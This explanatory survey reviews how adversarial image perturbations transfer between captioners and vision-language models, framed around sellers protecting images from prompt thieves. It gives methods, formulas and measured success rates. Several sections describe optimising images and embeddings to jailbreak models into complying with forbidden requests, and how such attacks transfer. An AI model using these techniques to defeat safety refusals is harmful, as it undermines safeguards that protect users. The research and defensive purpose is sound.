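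The captions' similarity to the target sentence, measured with CLIP's text encoders, rose from 0.452 on clean photographs to 0.543 on perturbed ones for BLIP-2, and from 0.417 to 0.522 for MiniGPT-4. For LLaVA, it rose only from 0.388 to 0.400. If 1 is a perfect match, the perturbations closed 17 per cent of the gap for BLIP-2, 18 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and 2 per cent for LLaVA. BLIP reached 0.755, but it was one of the surrogates, so that figure may not measure transfer at all.

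A second method, which matched the photograph directly with the target sentence, did worse on the other models. Its printed scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical under all five text encoders, so at least one of the two rows must be a copying error.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues call the success rate of these transfer attacks high, which seems too strong for LLaVA. They got much better results, such as 0.638 for BLIP-2, by sending trial images to the target model and adjusting the perturbation, but a seller can't do that. However, their measure is too strict for a seller's purposes, because a caption can be completely wrong without resembling the target text.

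An attacker who controls how the encoder classifies an image doesn't necessarily control the caption. Chen and colleagues perturbed 800 ImageNet photographs until the Inception-v3 classifier put each one in a chosen wrong category. They then gave the images to Show-and-Tell, which uses Inception-v3 as its encoder. Its captions mentioned the chosen category, or a broader one that contains it, for 34.5 per cent of the images perturbed with the iterative method and 22.4 per cent of those perturbed with C&W. Many of the other captions may still have been wrong, but the experiment did not measure that.

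The largest study of transfer, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), also had the most demanding goal. It used more than 40 models that take an image and text and answer in text. The researchers optimised images to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Each image had to work for many requests, and the answers had to be useful as well as forbidden. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers.

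The images always worked on the model used to compute them but had almost no effect on any other, even one that shared its image encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the set. This was true for three different sets of eight.

In one set of experiments, adversarial images transferred only partially, and only between nearly identical models. Four models started from the same encoder, the same language model and the same initial weights for the connection between them. The first was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first.

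Further training weakened transfer even between versions of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions. After three passes, the score was about 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent without the image. The image did not transfer at all to a model that started from the same weights but was trained in two stages instead of one. Transfer became strong only when the researchers optimised against eight models closely related to the target, and even then it was not strong for the two-stage model.

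Zhang and colleagues found nearly complete transfer between models with a shared encoder, while Schaeffer and colleagues found none, probably because the attacks had different goals. Damage to the embedding harms every model that uses it, whereas producing a particular long text also depends on how the rest of the model processes the embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore suggests that a seller should not try to choose what the thief's captioner writes, but it is no reason to expect that the seller's perturbation will fail on captioners with the same encoder.

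### The measurements side by side

The table lists the untargeted results first. The scores are on different scales, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The rows also differ in their images, methods and models.

| Study | Computed on → tested on | Image encoders | Goal | Budget | Result, clean → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | EVA-CLIP → BLIP-2 | same | wrong caption | 8/255 | correct matches: 32.3% → 1.4% |
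| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | same | wrong caption | 8/255 | CIDEr: 89.7 → 12.9 to 18.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP → BLIP-2 | same | wrong answers | 8/255 | score: 54.5 → 23.3 (retained effect 104%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP | same | wrong answers | 8/255 | score: 73.4 → 45.2 (retained effect 82%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP → LLaVA | different | wrong caption | 8/255 | CIDEr: 116.9 → 79.9 to 86.5 |
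| Han and colleagues | ALBEF → BLIP | different | wrong caption | 2/255 | CIDEr: 133.3 → 112.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | CLIP → BLIP-2 | different | wrong dish | 8/255 | accuracy: 35.8% → 29.7% (retained effect 18%) |
| Cui and colleagues | EVA-CLIP → LLaVA | different | wrong dish | 8/255 | accuracy: 31.8% → 17.2% (retained effect 54%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Show-and-Tell → Show-Attend-and-Tell | same design, different fine-tuning | chosen caption | no fixed limit; typically about 5/255 | BLEU-4 with target: 0.245, out of a possible 0.352 |
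| Zhao, Pang and colleagues | CLIP or BLIP → BLIP-2 | different | chosen caption | 8/255 | similarity to target: 0.452 → 0.543 |
| Zhao, Pang and colleagues | CLIP or BLIP → LLaVA | different | chosen caption | 8/255 | similarity to target: 0.388 → 0.400 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | eight models → others | some the same | compliance with forbidden requests | no limit in the objective | almost no change |
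| Schaeffer and colleagues | one model → near-identical models | same | compliance with forbidden requests | no limit in the objective | about 15% → 40 to 60% |

An untargeted perturbation with a budget of 8/255 does most of its damage to captioners that share the surrogate's encoder, even if their language model differs. It typically keeps between a seventh and a half of its effect on captioners with a different encoder, and almost none on easy tasks. A thief who replaces BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP would probably still get bad captions from a protected showcase, while one who switches to LLaVA would mostly get usable ones.

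### Pairs with little published data

There is the least evidence for the models that prompt thieves are known to use. For BLIP with ViT-Base and BLIP with ViT-Large, these studies give only one figure, from the PromptGuard experiment. The closest other evidence is Han and colleagues' result for transfer from ALBEF to BLIP, which suggests that a perturbation would lose most but not all of its effect. This is consistent with the PromptGuard result.

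Researchers still often test transfer from ALBEF to BLIP. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) does so for captioning, as does *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which computes a single perturbation for all images. The second study also tries CLIP as the surrogate, and reports notably weaker transfer to captioning than to the matching task it computed the perturbation for. Tests like these are good for comparing methods, but a seller can't use them to work out how much protection carries over from one size of BLIP to another.

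The attacker may also use a fine-tuned copy of a public model. The seller can download the original weights of BLIP and BLIP-2, but may not have the weights of PromptStealer's fine-tuned BLIP or the versions of BLIP-2 fine-tuned on COCO. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that a perturbation can still work despite this kind of difference. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect faded with further training, but their attack had a much harder goal. A seller who computes a perturbation on the public BLIP therefore has a reasonable chance of spoiling PromptStealer's subject line, though not the modifiers.

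Little is known about recent general-purpose models. Han and colleagues show examples in which GPT-4 and Bing Chat misdescribed images perturbed against another model, but they used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and don't report a success rate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* tests captions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL. The developers of GPT-4o and Claude don't publish their image encoders, so if a thief switches to one of these models, the seller can't check whether its encoder is related to the one the defence was tuned to.

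## Why a perturbation that fools one model misses another

For a small perturbation, the sum of pixel changes times gradients also estimates the effect on a held-out model, provided the gradients are the held-out model's own:

change in the held-out model's loss ≈ δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + δ₃g₃ + … = δ · g

Each change in the perturbation has the same sign as the surrogate's gradient, so to first order every change increases the surrogate's loss. The same change increases the held-out model's loss only where the two models' gradients have the same sign. Where the signs differ, it slightly improves the held-out model's output.

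### How far the gradients agree

Suppose an image has only four pixel values and the budget is 8 steps.

| Pixel | Surrogate's gradient | Change | Held-out model's gradient | Effect on surrogate's loss | Effect on held-out model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.003 | +8 | +0.002 | +0.024 | +0.016 |
| 2 | −0.002 | −8 | +0.003 | +0.016 | −0.024 |
| 3 | +0.001 | +8 | −0.001 | +0.008 | −0.008 |
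| 4 | −0.001 | −8 | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.032 |
| Total | | | | +0.056 | +0.016 |

With access to the held-out model, the maker would have changed the pixels by +8, +8, −8 and −8, and raised that model's loss by 0.080. The transferred perturbation therefore achieves 20 per cent of the possible increase. The two models' gradients agree in sign at pixels 1 and 4, which account for 60 per cent of the total size of the held-out model's gradient. At pixels 2 and 3, which account for the other 40 per cent, the perturbation lowers the loss, so the net effect is 60 minus 40, or 20 per cent.

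If a share q of the held-out gradient's total size lies where the signs agree, the retained effect is 2q − 1. The retained effects of 18 and 54 per cent measured between CLIP and EVA-CLIP captioners would then correspond to agreement of 59 and 77 per cent. This conversion is rough because the effects were measured in accuracy, not loss, and the perturbations were computed over many steps.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out this account in detail. If the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of each pixel value, the retained effect is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

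R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

where ĝ is the surrogate's gradient. In the example R is 0.14.

In an image with 150,528 pixel values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.14 is well above chance. A perturbation may also be stronger than it needs to be. By the linear estimate, a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 that kept a quarter of its effect on another model would do as much damage as a white-box perturbation of 2/255, which was enough to ruin LLaVA's captions.

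Demontis and colleagues tested this explanation on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogates and the held-out models on separate sets of digits. When a surrogate's gradients agreed more closely with a held-out model's, the perturbations computed on the two models were more alike, and the transferred perturbations caused an error rate closer to that of a white-box attack. The same pattern appeared in classifiers that detect malicious Android apps.

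Transfer depended on more than agreement. Held-out models with larger gradients were easier to mislead, whatever the surrogate. Simpler surrogates, which the researchers had regularised more strongly (penalised for complexity during training), also produced perturbations that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. A complex surrogate has an irregular loss with many small peaks, so optimising a perturbation against it can end on a peak that other models don't have.

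A small captioner isn't necessarily a better surrogate than a large one. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity between models trained with different learning algorithms, and their digit images had only 784 pixels and two possible answers.

Later work finds that gradient similarity only partly explains transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that higher gradient similarity went with better transfer for every pair of models tested. In many cases, though, transfer peaked partway through the surrogate's training and then declined, while gradient similarity hardly fell. The smoothness of the surrogate's loss may explain the decline. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) connects smoothness with Demontis and colleagues' result, arguing that a smoother model is also less complex.

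This account needs a small change for PromptGuard because the gradient of its loss is zero at the original image. A small perturbation δ moves the embedding by about Jδ, where J is a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. PromptGuard in effect looks for a δ that makes this movement large. The same δ moves a held-out encoder's embedding by about J′δ, where J′ is that encoder's own table. For the perturbation to transfer, both encoders must be sensitive to the same patterns of pixel changes, but their embeddings don't have to move in the same direction.

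### Features that models learn from the same data

Two models trained separately have no obvious reason to agree about tens of thousands of tiny pixel changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the agreement comes from the training data. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a model could compute from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f averaging zero:

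- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that the feature helps to predict the class.
- f is robustly useful if the average is still positive after someone has perturbed every image within the budget to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It might be a faint texture that people don't notice but that occurs more often in one class. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, so separately trained models are likely to pick up many of the same non-robust ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature misleads every model that relies on it.

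To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They used the same wrong class for every image of a given kind, so a classifier that relied on what a person could see would get ordinary images wrong. They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 43.7 per cent correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10 per cent. An ordinary classifier scored 95.3 per cent. The new classifier could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so they must contain real information about the classes.

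The group also trained five network designs on relabelled images made with one surrogate, a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally, the surrogate's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images. Shared features would produce this result, but five designs and one surrogate are limited evidence.

Some perturbations do not transfer. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed such perturbations and found that a classifier cannot learn the classes from them. A perturbation can therefore exploit either a feature that many models share or a peculiarity of one network, and its maker cannot tell which from the surrogate's loss alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, most models that perform well should share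 these non-robust features.

### The same function in rotated coordinates

Shared features do not easily explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed on almost every other model. Their images were jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and perturbed images often transfer between classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest that transfer depends on what the perturbation changes. They argue that changes to a model's input can transfer, but changes to its internal representation do not unless the two models' representations line up.

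They prove this for a simple case. A network turns an image x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Two networks can differ only by a rotation Q of their representations and weights. If the first has representation φ(x) and weights w, the second has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any perturbation harms both equally.

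Now suppose that someone adds a change d directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd). If d can have a length of at most ε, the most harmful choice for the first network points along its weights, d = εw/‖w‖, and changes its output by ε‖w‖. Dividing the second network's change by the first's gives the transfer ratio:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

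where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. In two dimensions, a rotation by 60 degrees would leave half the effect.

With many dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost nothing. It turns w to a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/H, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is slightly smaller:

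average of |R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

This is about 0.029 for H = 768, the width of BLIP's ViT-Base encoder, and 0.025 for H = 1,024, the width of ViT-Large. So on average the second network's output changes by about 3 per cent as much as the first's, and half the time it changes in the opposite direction.

Large values of R are very rare. The probability that |R| is at least t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). With 768 dimensions, that is about 4 per cent for t = 0.1 and less than one in two million for t = 0.2. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the average harm is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. They also write that the harm falls exponentially, but this is true only of the probability of large values.

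### Tests on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. For 20 images of one class, they looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign them all to a chosen wrong class. When they added the perturbation to the pixels, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used to compute it. When they instead added a perturbation to the output of an internal layer, it worked on the original classifier but rarely on others. Some transfer remained at the first layer they tried, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much by that layer.

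The budgets in this experiment ran from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about 64 steps out of 255. The experiment still supports the distinction between inputs and representations, but it doesn't show how well a nearly invisible perturbation transfers.

For language models, the researchers optimised 80 embeddings to place before the user's request, bypassing the text input. This jailbreak mostly failed on separately developed models of the same width, but it transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models.

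A second measure of similarity, CKA, compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another, and rotating a representation doesn't change the score. Some pairs of separately developed models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA despite low cosine similarity. These pairs resemble the rotated networks in the proof because they arrange inputs similarly but in different coordinates.

The tests on vision-language models used the Prismatic family, whose members combine ready-made image encoders and language models in different ways. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Text jailbreaks optimised on two of these models had success rates from 0 to 100 per cent on the 14 others. Images did worse, and Gupta and colleagues argue that this is because text is the model's real input, while an image acts more like a change to its internal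 state.

They then optimised a change to the projector's output, using only the language model behind it, and this change did transfer. They conclude that differences between the models' projectors stop image jailbreaks from transferring. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. In their abstract, they attribute the transfer to aligned representations just after the projector, but no pair of models had similar representations there. Models that shared a language model had similar representations only in its final layer.

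### Applying the theory to BLIP

Applying this theory to PromptGuard is an inference. Gupta and colleagues studied models in which a projector connects a separate image encoder to a language model, whereas BLIP's encoder and decoder are trained together and connected through cross-attention. PromptGuard also counts as a change to the input under the paper's definition because it changes pixels, even though its objective is to move an embedding.

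If the perturbation failed on ViT-Large, and the thief's recovery wasn't just the result of better captions, the two encoders must respond differently to the same pixel changes. A rotation between their embeddings could not explain the failure. PromptGuard's loss is the cosine between the embeddings of the original and the protected image, and rotating both leaves that cosine unchanged, so the perturbation would have transferred perfectly. The two encoders' embeddings also have different widths, so no rotation can turn one into the other.

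The theory may still be relevant in a weaker form. Training pushes two captioners towards similar captions, but not directly towards similar embeddings. A perturbation chosen for its effect on one model's embedding may therefore depend on internal details that the other model lacks. PromptGuard has no term that favours features the models share over such details.

The two encoders share their patch size, their training objectives and much of their training data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the encoders should have learned many of the same non-robust features, which is a reason to expect at least some transfer.

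BLIP's ViT-Base and ViT-Large image encoders differ in depth and training as well as in their weights. In ViT-Large, a pixel change passes through twice as many layers before it reaches the embedding. Li and colleagues started both encoders from networks already trained on ImageNet. The two sizes need different starting networks, so the encoders had been trained separately before BLIP's training began. The learning rates and batch sizes also differed slightly.

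The resulting captioners perform similarly on ordinary photographs. With the best training captions, the smaller one scored 133.3 CIDEr on COCO and the larger one 136.7. But the standard training included no perturbed images, so it did nothing to make the two models agree on them.

The encoders may also rely on different parts of the image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide transfer into two steps: the perturbation must disturb the held-out model's encoder, and the disturbance must then pass through the rest of the model and change the text. In their example, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 give most weight to different regions of the same picture. They argue that a perturbation concentrated on one encoder's regions can miss the other's.

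They found that such maps can overlap very little. They took the most important fifth of the patches for each model and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of patches in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP's ViT-L/14 was 0.112, close to the roughly 0.111 expected for two random sets of that size. The patches most relevant to a written description of the image had an overlap of 0.223 with LLaVA's.

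But LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, and perturbations computed on that encoder badly degrade LLaVA's answers. Different attention maps therefore don't prevent transfer when the models share an encoder. They could still affect transfer between ViT-Base and ViT-Large, where the perturbation has to work on a different encoder first.

PromptGuard most likely failed because many of its pixel changes exploited details of ViT-Base that ViT-Large did not share. Both encoders are public, so anyone could test this without stealing prompts, by measuring how far protecting a showcase shifts its embedding in each encoder and how well the two captioners' pixel gradients agree. Zhao and colleagues report neither measurement.

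### Why a shared encoder helps

If two captioners have the same frozen encoder, the perturbation changes the encoder's output in exactly the same way for both, whatever the maker used to compute it. Only the second of Zhang, Bai and colleagues' steps remains. The gradients are also related. By the chain rule, a captioner's gradient with respect to the pixels is

g = Jᵀh

where J is the encoder's table of sensitivities and h is the gradient with respect to the embedding. Captioners that share an encoder have the same J for a given image and differ only in h. Pixel changes that hardly affect the embedding are harmless to both, and changes that move it a long way threaten both.

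The rest of the captioner may still use the embedding differently. The figure of 0.029 could mislead here because it describes the effect on a single output number, whereas a captioner's later layers combine the embedding's numbers in many ways. A rotation changes a disturbance's direction but not its length, so a large disturbance that has little effect on one combination will probably affect others. It can still produce a wrong caption, even if it doesn't produce the words the attacker wanted.

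This would explain why sharing an encoder helped so much in the tests of wrong captions but not at all in most of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. For a jailbreak, the direction of the disturbance matters as much as its size. The connector between encoder and language model may also explain why their images failed on the model trained in two stages. The first stage trained the connector while the language model stayed frozen, which in effect gave the connector a different starting point for the joint training. Schaeffer and colleagues take this failure as strong evidence that the connection is critical.

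They also suggest that transfer fails because an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A 20-token text jailbreak has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, while a 512 by 512 pixel image has about 10 to the power of two million. The optimiser can therefore easily find an image that works on the surrogate for reasons that apply to no other model. This fits their finding that attacking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as attacking one. But image perturbations against classifiers have similar freedom and often transfer, so freedom alone can't explain the failure.

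In BLIP-2, Li and colleagues removed the encoder's last layer and passed on the output of the layer before it. A seller who downloads the complete encoder and computes a perturbation to disturb its final embedding is therefore targeting a layer that BLIP-2 doesn't use. The perturbation would probably still do damage, because all the earlier layers are the same, but targeting the output that the captioner receives should work better.

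### Whether large models are becoming more alike

Transfer might become easier as models grow. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which the internal representations of different models converge as the models get larger. One reason to expect convergence is that developers now train most large models on similar internet data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if the hypothesis is right, a single perturbation, even one made in representation space, might eventually work on many models.

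That would help sellers, but the hypothesis is mainly about which inputs a model represents as similar. Two models can represent the same inputs as similar but use different coordinates, as the language models with high CKA and low cosine similarity seem to do. A perturbation of one model's representation would then fail to transfer to the other. A seller perturbs the pixels instead, so different coordinates don't prevent transfer, but the models would also have to represent perturbed images similarly. Two models that both place photographs of dogs close together can still respond differently to a faint pattern that ordinary photographs don't contain.

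There is little evidence so far that convergence between models protects prompts. *Demystifying Prompt Stealing Attacks against Synthetic Video* (2026) tested a perturbation meant to make a video captioner stop before writing a word. It worked every time on Video-LLaMA, the captioner used to compute it, but an attacker who switched to another captioner could steal prompts again with no noticeable loss of quality. The perturbation had to produce one particular output, an empty caption, so this result is only weak evidence about perturbations that only need to make a caption wrong.

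Timing also limits what a seller could gain if captioning models converge. A perturbation published today depends on the features of today's surrogate, and future captioners may become more like one another without becoming more like an old BLIP with a ViT-Base encoder. In that case, only perturbations computed on the newer models would transfer better.

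## Making a perturbation work on captioners its maker has not seen

A seller who optimises a perturbation against one encoder cannot tell which features other encoders share and which are peculiar to that one. Methods that improve transfer therefore change the optimisation by averaging over several encoders, cropping the picture at random, aiming at the embedding of a different picture, or subtracting part of the gradient. Researchers developed most of these methods to attack captioners, but a seller can use them unchanged.

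Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the objective that many recent methods share as

maximise (1/M) · Σᵢ sim( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(t) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture to protect, t is a target picture that shows something else, E₁ to E_M are the surrogate image encoders, and sim is usually cosine similarity. The seller needs only encoders that anyone can download, not captions or a language model.

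### Several encoders at once

Averaging over encoders strengthens the part of the gradient that they share, because the parts peculiar to each encoder point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose each encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length s and a private part of length p, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the average gradient of M surrogates and the gradient of a held-out encoder is then

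cos θ = s² / ( √(s² + p²/M) · √(s² + p²) )

If one surrogate has a cosine of 0.25 with the held-out encoder, three surrogates together reach 0.35 and eight reach 0.43. The cosine cannot exceed 0.5 however many surrogates are added, because the held-out encoder has a private part too. Closely related encoders probably have overlapping private parts, so adding near-copies should help less than the formula suggests.

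Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, tried to make captioners name a chosen wrong subject, such as a cat in a picture of a statue. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and one captioner's encoder as the surrogate, fewer than 1 per cent of the images worked on other captioners. With eight CLIP-type encoders and the same budget, the average rose to 58 per cent, with rates of 73 per cent for LLaVA, 81 per cent for BLIP-3 and 19 per cent for CogVLM.

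The ensemble doesn't account for all of this rise. Wu and colleagues also switched to a momentum-based optimiser meant to avoid poor local optima. The eight encoders include CLIP's ViT-L/14, which LLaVA uses, so LLaVA was hardly a held-out model.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the ensemble's contribution. Their method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Replacing the ensemble with a single encoder reduced success by about 40 per cent. They suggest that the mix of patch sizes matters because encoders with small patches add fine detail to the perturbation, while those with large patches preserve its overall structure.

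Shahgir and colleagues tested attacks using ensembles of three and five encoders. They perturbed ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and had six downloadable captioners describe them. A language model scored each caption from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the same captioner's description of the target picture, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. PRAFAttack, the strongest existing method they tested, succeeded 61.6 per cent of the time with three encoders and 72.6 per cent with five, but using five took about 16 times as much computation. The gain was largest for InternVL3.5, possibly because the five encoders included the one from its predecessor, InternVL3.

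These results don't contradict the failure of eight-model ensembles to produce transferable jailbreaks, which are a much harder goal.

### Random crops and resizing

At each step, M-Attack crops a random 50 to 100 per cent of the picture, enlarges the crop to full size and computes the gradient from it. A pixel pattern then helps only if it works at many positions and scales. This probably improves transfer because a pattern that depends on where a ViT-B/16's patch boundaries fall is likely to fail on a model with 14-pixel patches or a larger input. Random resizing makes such a pattern fail on the surrogate too, so the optimisation no longer favours it.

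When Li and colleagues left out the cropping, the perturbed picture's embedding came closest to the target's on the surrogates, but the attack mostly failed on commercial captioners. A seller therefore can't judge from the surrogate loss how well a perturbation will transfer. Rotating or shifting the picture also worked fairly well, while random colour changes, which leave every detail in place, did much worse. Cropping the target picture as well made little difference.

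*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* measures how such random changes, or augmentation, affect attacks on matching images to captions. The attack perturbed only the images, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and TCL as the held-out model. It pushed the right caption out of first place for 11.6 per cent of photographs with augmentation and 5.3 per cent without. Augmentation more than doubled the success rate but left it low, which suggests that it works best together with an ensemble.

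### Aiming at another picture

PromptGuard may push the showcase's embedding in any direction, including one that has no meaning in encoders other than BLIP's ViT-Base. Pushing the embedding towards that of a target picture gives a direction that other encoders should share, since any good encoder distinguishes a bird from a baseball game.

The seller uses the target caption only to steer the optimisation. Making a captioner produce a chosen caption is harder than making it produce any wrong one, but the seller still succeeds if the thief's captioner describes neither the showcase nor the target.

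Zhao, Pang and colleagues had already found that matching the embedding of a target picture transfers better than matching that of a target sentence. *Chain of Attack*, by Xie, Bie and colleagues, reports results on the captioner UniDiffuser, measured by CLIP similarity to the intended text on a scale of 0 to 100. Aiming at a sentence scored 65.6 and aiming at a picture scored 70.0. The paper's own method, which aims at both, scored 75.2, slightly higher than the 74.3 scored by a method that sends trial images to the captioner and adjusts the perturbation.

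Chain of Attack updates the description of the picture as the picture changes:

1. A public captioner describes the current version of the perturbed picture.
2. The method combines the embeddings of the picture and of this new caption into a weighted average. It has already done the same for the original picture and for the target.
3. The next change to the pixels moves the combined embedding towards the target's and away from the original's.

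In one example, the caption changes from "A bird in the park" to "Two young boys playing baseball on a ...". Xie and colleagues also propose a scoring rule that suits sellers better than most. A caption scores 0 if it resembles the original, 1 if it resembles the target, and 0.5 if it resembles neither. A seller would count either of the last two results as a full success.

The optimisation can also match intermediate layers as well as the final embedding. PRAFAttack compares the perturbed and target pictures at several of these layers, patch by patch, and ignores the patches that match worst. Shahgir and colleagues trained a network to produce perturbations, and it succeeded 53.4 per cent of the time with this loss and 41.6 per cent with a simpler contrastive loss from another method. Matching intermediate layers may help because some captioners, such as BLIP-2, don't use the last layer.

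All these figures compare one kind of target with another, so they don't show how much PromptGuard, which has no target, would gain from having one.

### Subtracting what is peculiar to the surrogate

An ensemble averages out the peculiarities of its surrogate models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (June 2026) instead tries to estimate and remove the peculiarities of a single surrogate. Its method, DeBias-Attack, computes a second perturbation on an almost meaningless image, the average of all the pictures in a dataset plus faint noise. Because the image has little content, a perturbation that works on it should depend more on the surrogate than on what a picture shows. In a preliminary test with CLIP as the surrogate, these perturbations transferred relatively well to another CLIP model but poorly to ALBEF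 and TCL.

At each step, the method computes a main gradient m for the ordinary perturbation and a reference gradient r for the second one, both on the real picture. It then removes most of what they have in common:

d = m − β · c · r, where c = max(m · r, 0) / ‖r‖²

The correction strength β is 0.9. Suppose a picture has three pixel values, with main gradient m = (4, 1, −1) and reference gradient r = (2, 2, 0). Then m · r is 10, ‖r‖² is 8 and c is 1.25, so d is (1.75, −1.25, −1). The final perturbation follows the sign of the sum of d and its own uncorrected gradient. If that gradient is about equal to m, the sum is about (5.75, −0.25, −2). The correction has reversed the change to the second pixel value, where the main gradient was weak and the reference gradient strong, and has kept the direction of the other two changes.

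With ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the correction raised the success rate on a CLIP model from 56.9 to 70.1 per cent. An attack succeeds if the right caption no longer ranks first. On TCL, which resembles ALBEF, success fell slightly, from 93.3 to 91.9 per cent. Removing the whole common part (β = 1) gave only 63.9 per cent on the CLIP model. The best setting may therefore differ for other models, and a seller can't tune it on a captioner they don't know. The attack also replaces a word in the text, which a seller can't do.

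The captioning results are more relevant. The paper took perturbations computed for image-text matching and tested them on a captioner that appears to be BLIP, judging by its clean CIDEr score of 133.3. DeBias-Attack lowered this score to 56.3, a loss of 58 per cent, while the best earlier method lowered it to 59.7 and an older one, SGA, to 91.2. The correction may have contributed little, but the result is encouraging for sellers. In earlier tests with a budget of 2/255, transfer from ALBEF to BLIP caused a loss of at most about 16 per cent, so recent methods with a budget of 8/255 can do much more damage.

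The reported success rates for larger captioners are 67.7 per cent for Claude 3.5, 67.5 per cent for GPT-4o, 30.8 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 10.5 per cent for BLIP-2. A caption counts as a failure of the captioner if its CLIP similarity to the image is below the average for clean images. About half of all clean captions would normally fall below their own average, so 67 per cent may be only a modest effect. But BLIP-2 should then have scored about 50 per cent with no perturbation at all, not 10.5 per cent. Perhaps images whose clean captions were already below the average were excluded first, but the paper reports no such exclusion for this test.

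The average similarities also suggest a weak effect. After the attack, they were between 0.297 and 0.330 for the four captioners, close to the average of 0.31 that Wu and colleagues measured for ordinary captions of unperturbed pictures. The two studies may have used different CLIP models, but most captions of the perturbed images probably still described them.

### The cost of protecting many pictures

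Cropping, ensembles and intermediate layers all increase the computation needed for each perturbation. PRAFAttack with five encoders takes 300 steps and about 893 trillion arithmetic operations per picture, or roughly half a minute on a GPU that sustains 30 trillion operations a second. That is practical for a seller with twenty showcases, but a marketplace with a million pictures may want a faster method.

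Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network, SPARK, to produce perturbations directly. It takes the picture, the target's embeddings and a random starting perturbation, then improves the perturbation in four passes. On the six downloadable captioners, SPARK alone succeeded 53.4 per cent of the time and used about 150 times less computation than the three-encoder PRAFAttack. Its output is also a good starting point for other methods. Starting from that output, 50 steps of PRAFAttack raised the success rate to 63.4 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for 300 steps from a random start.

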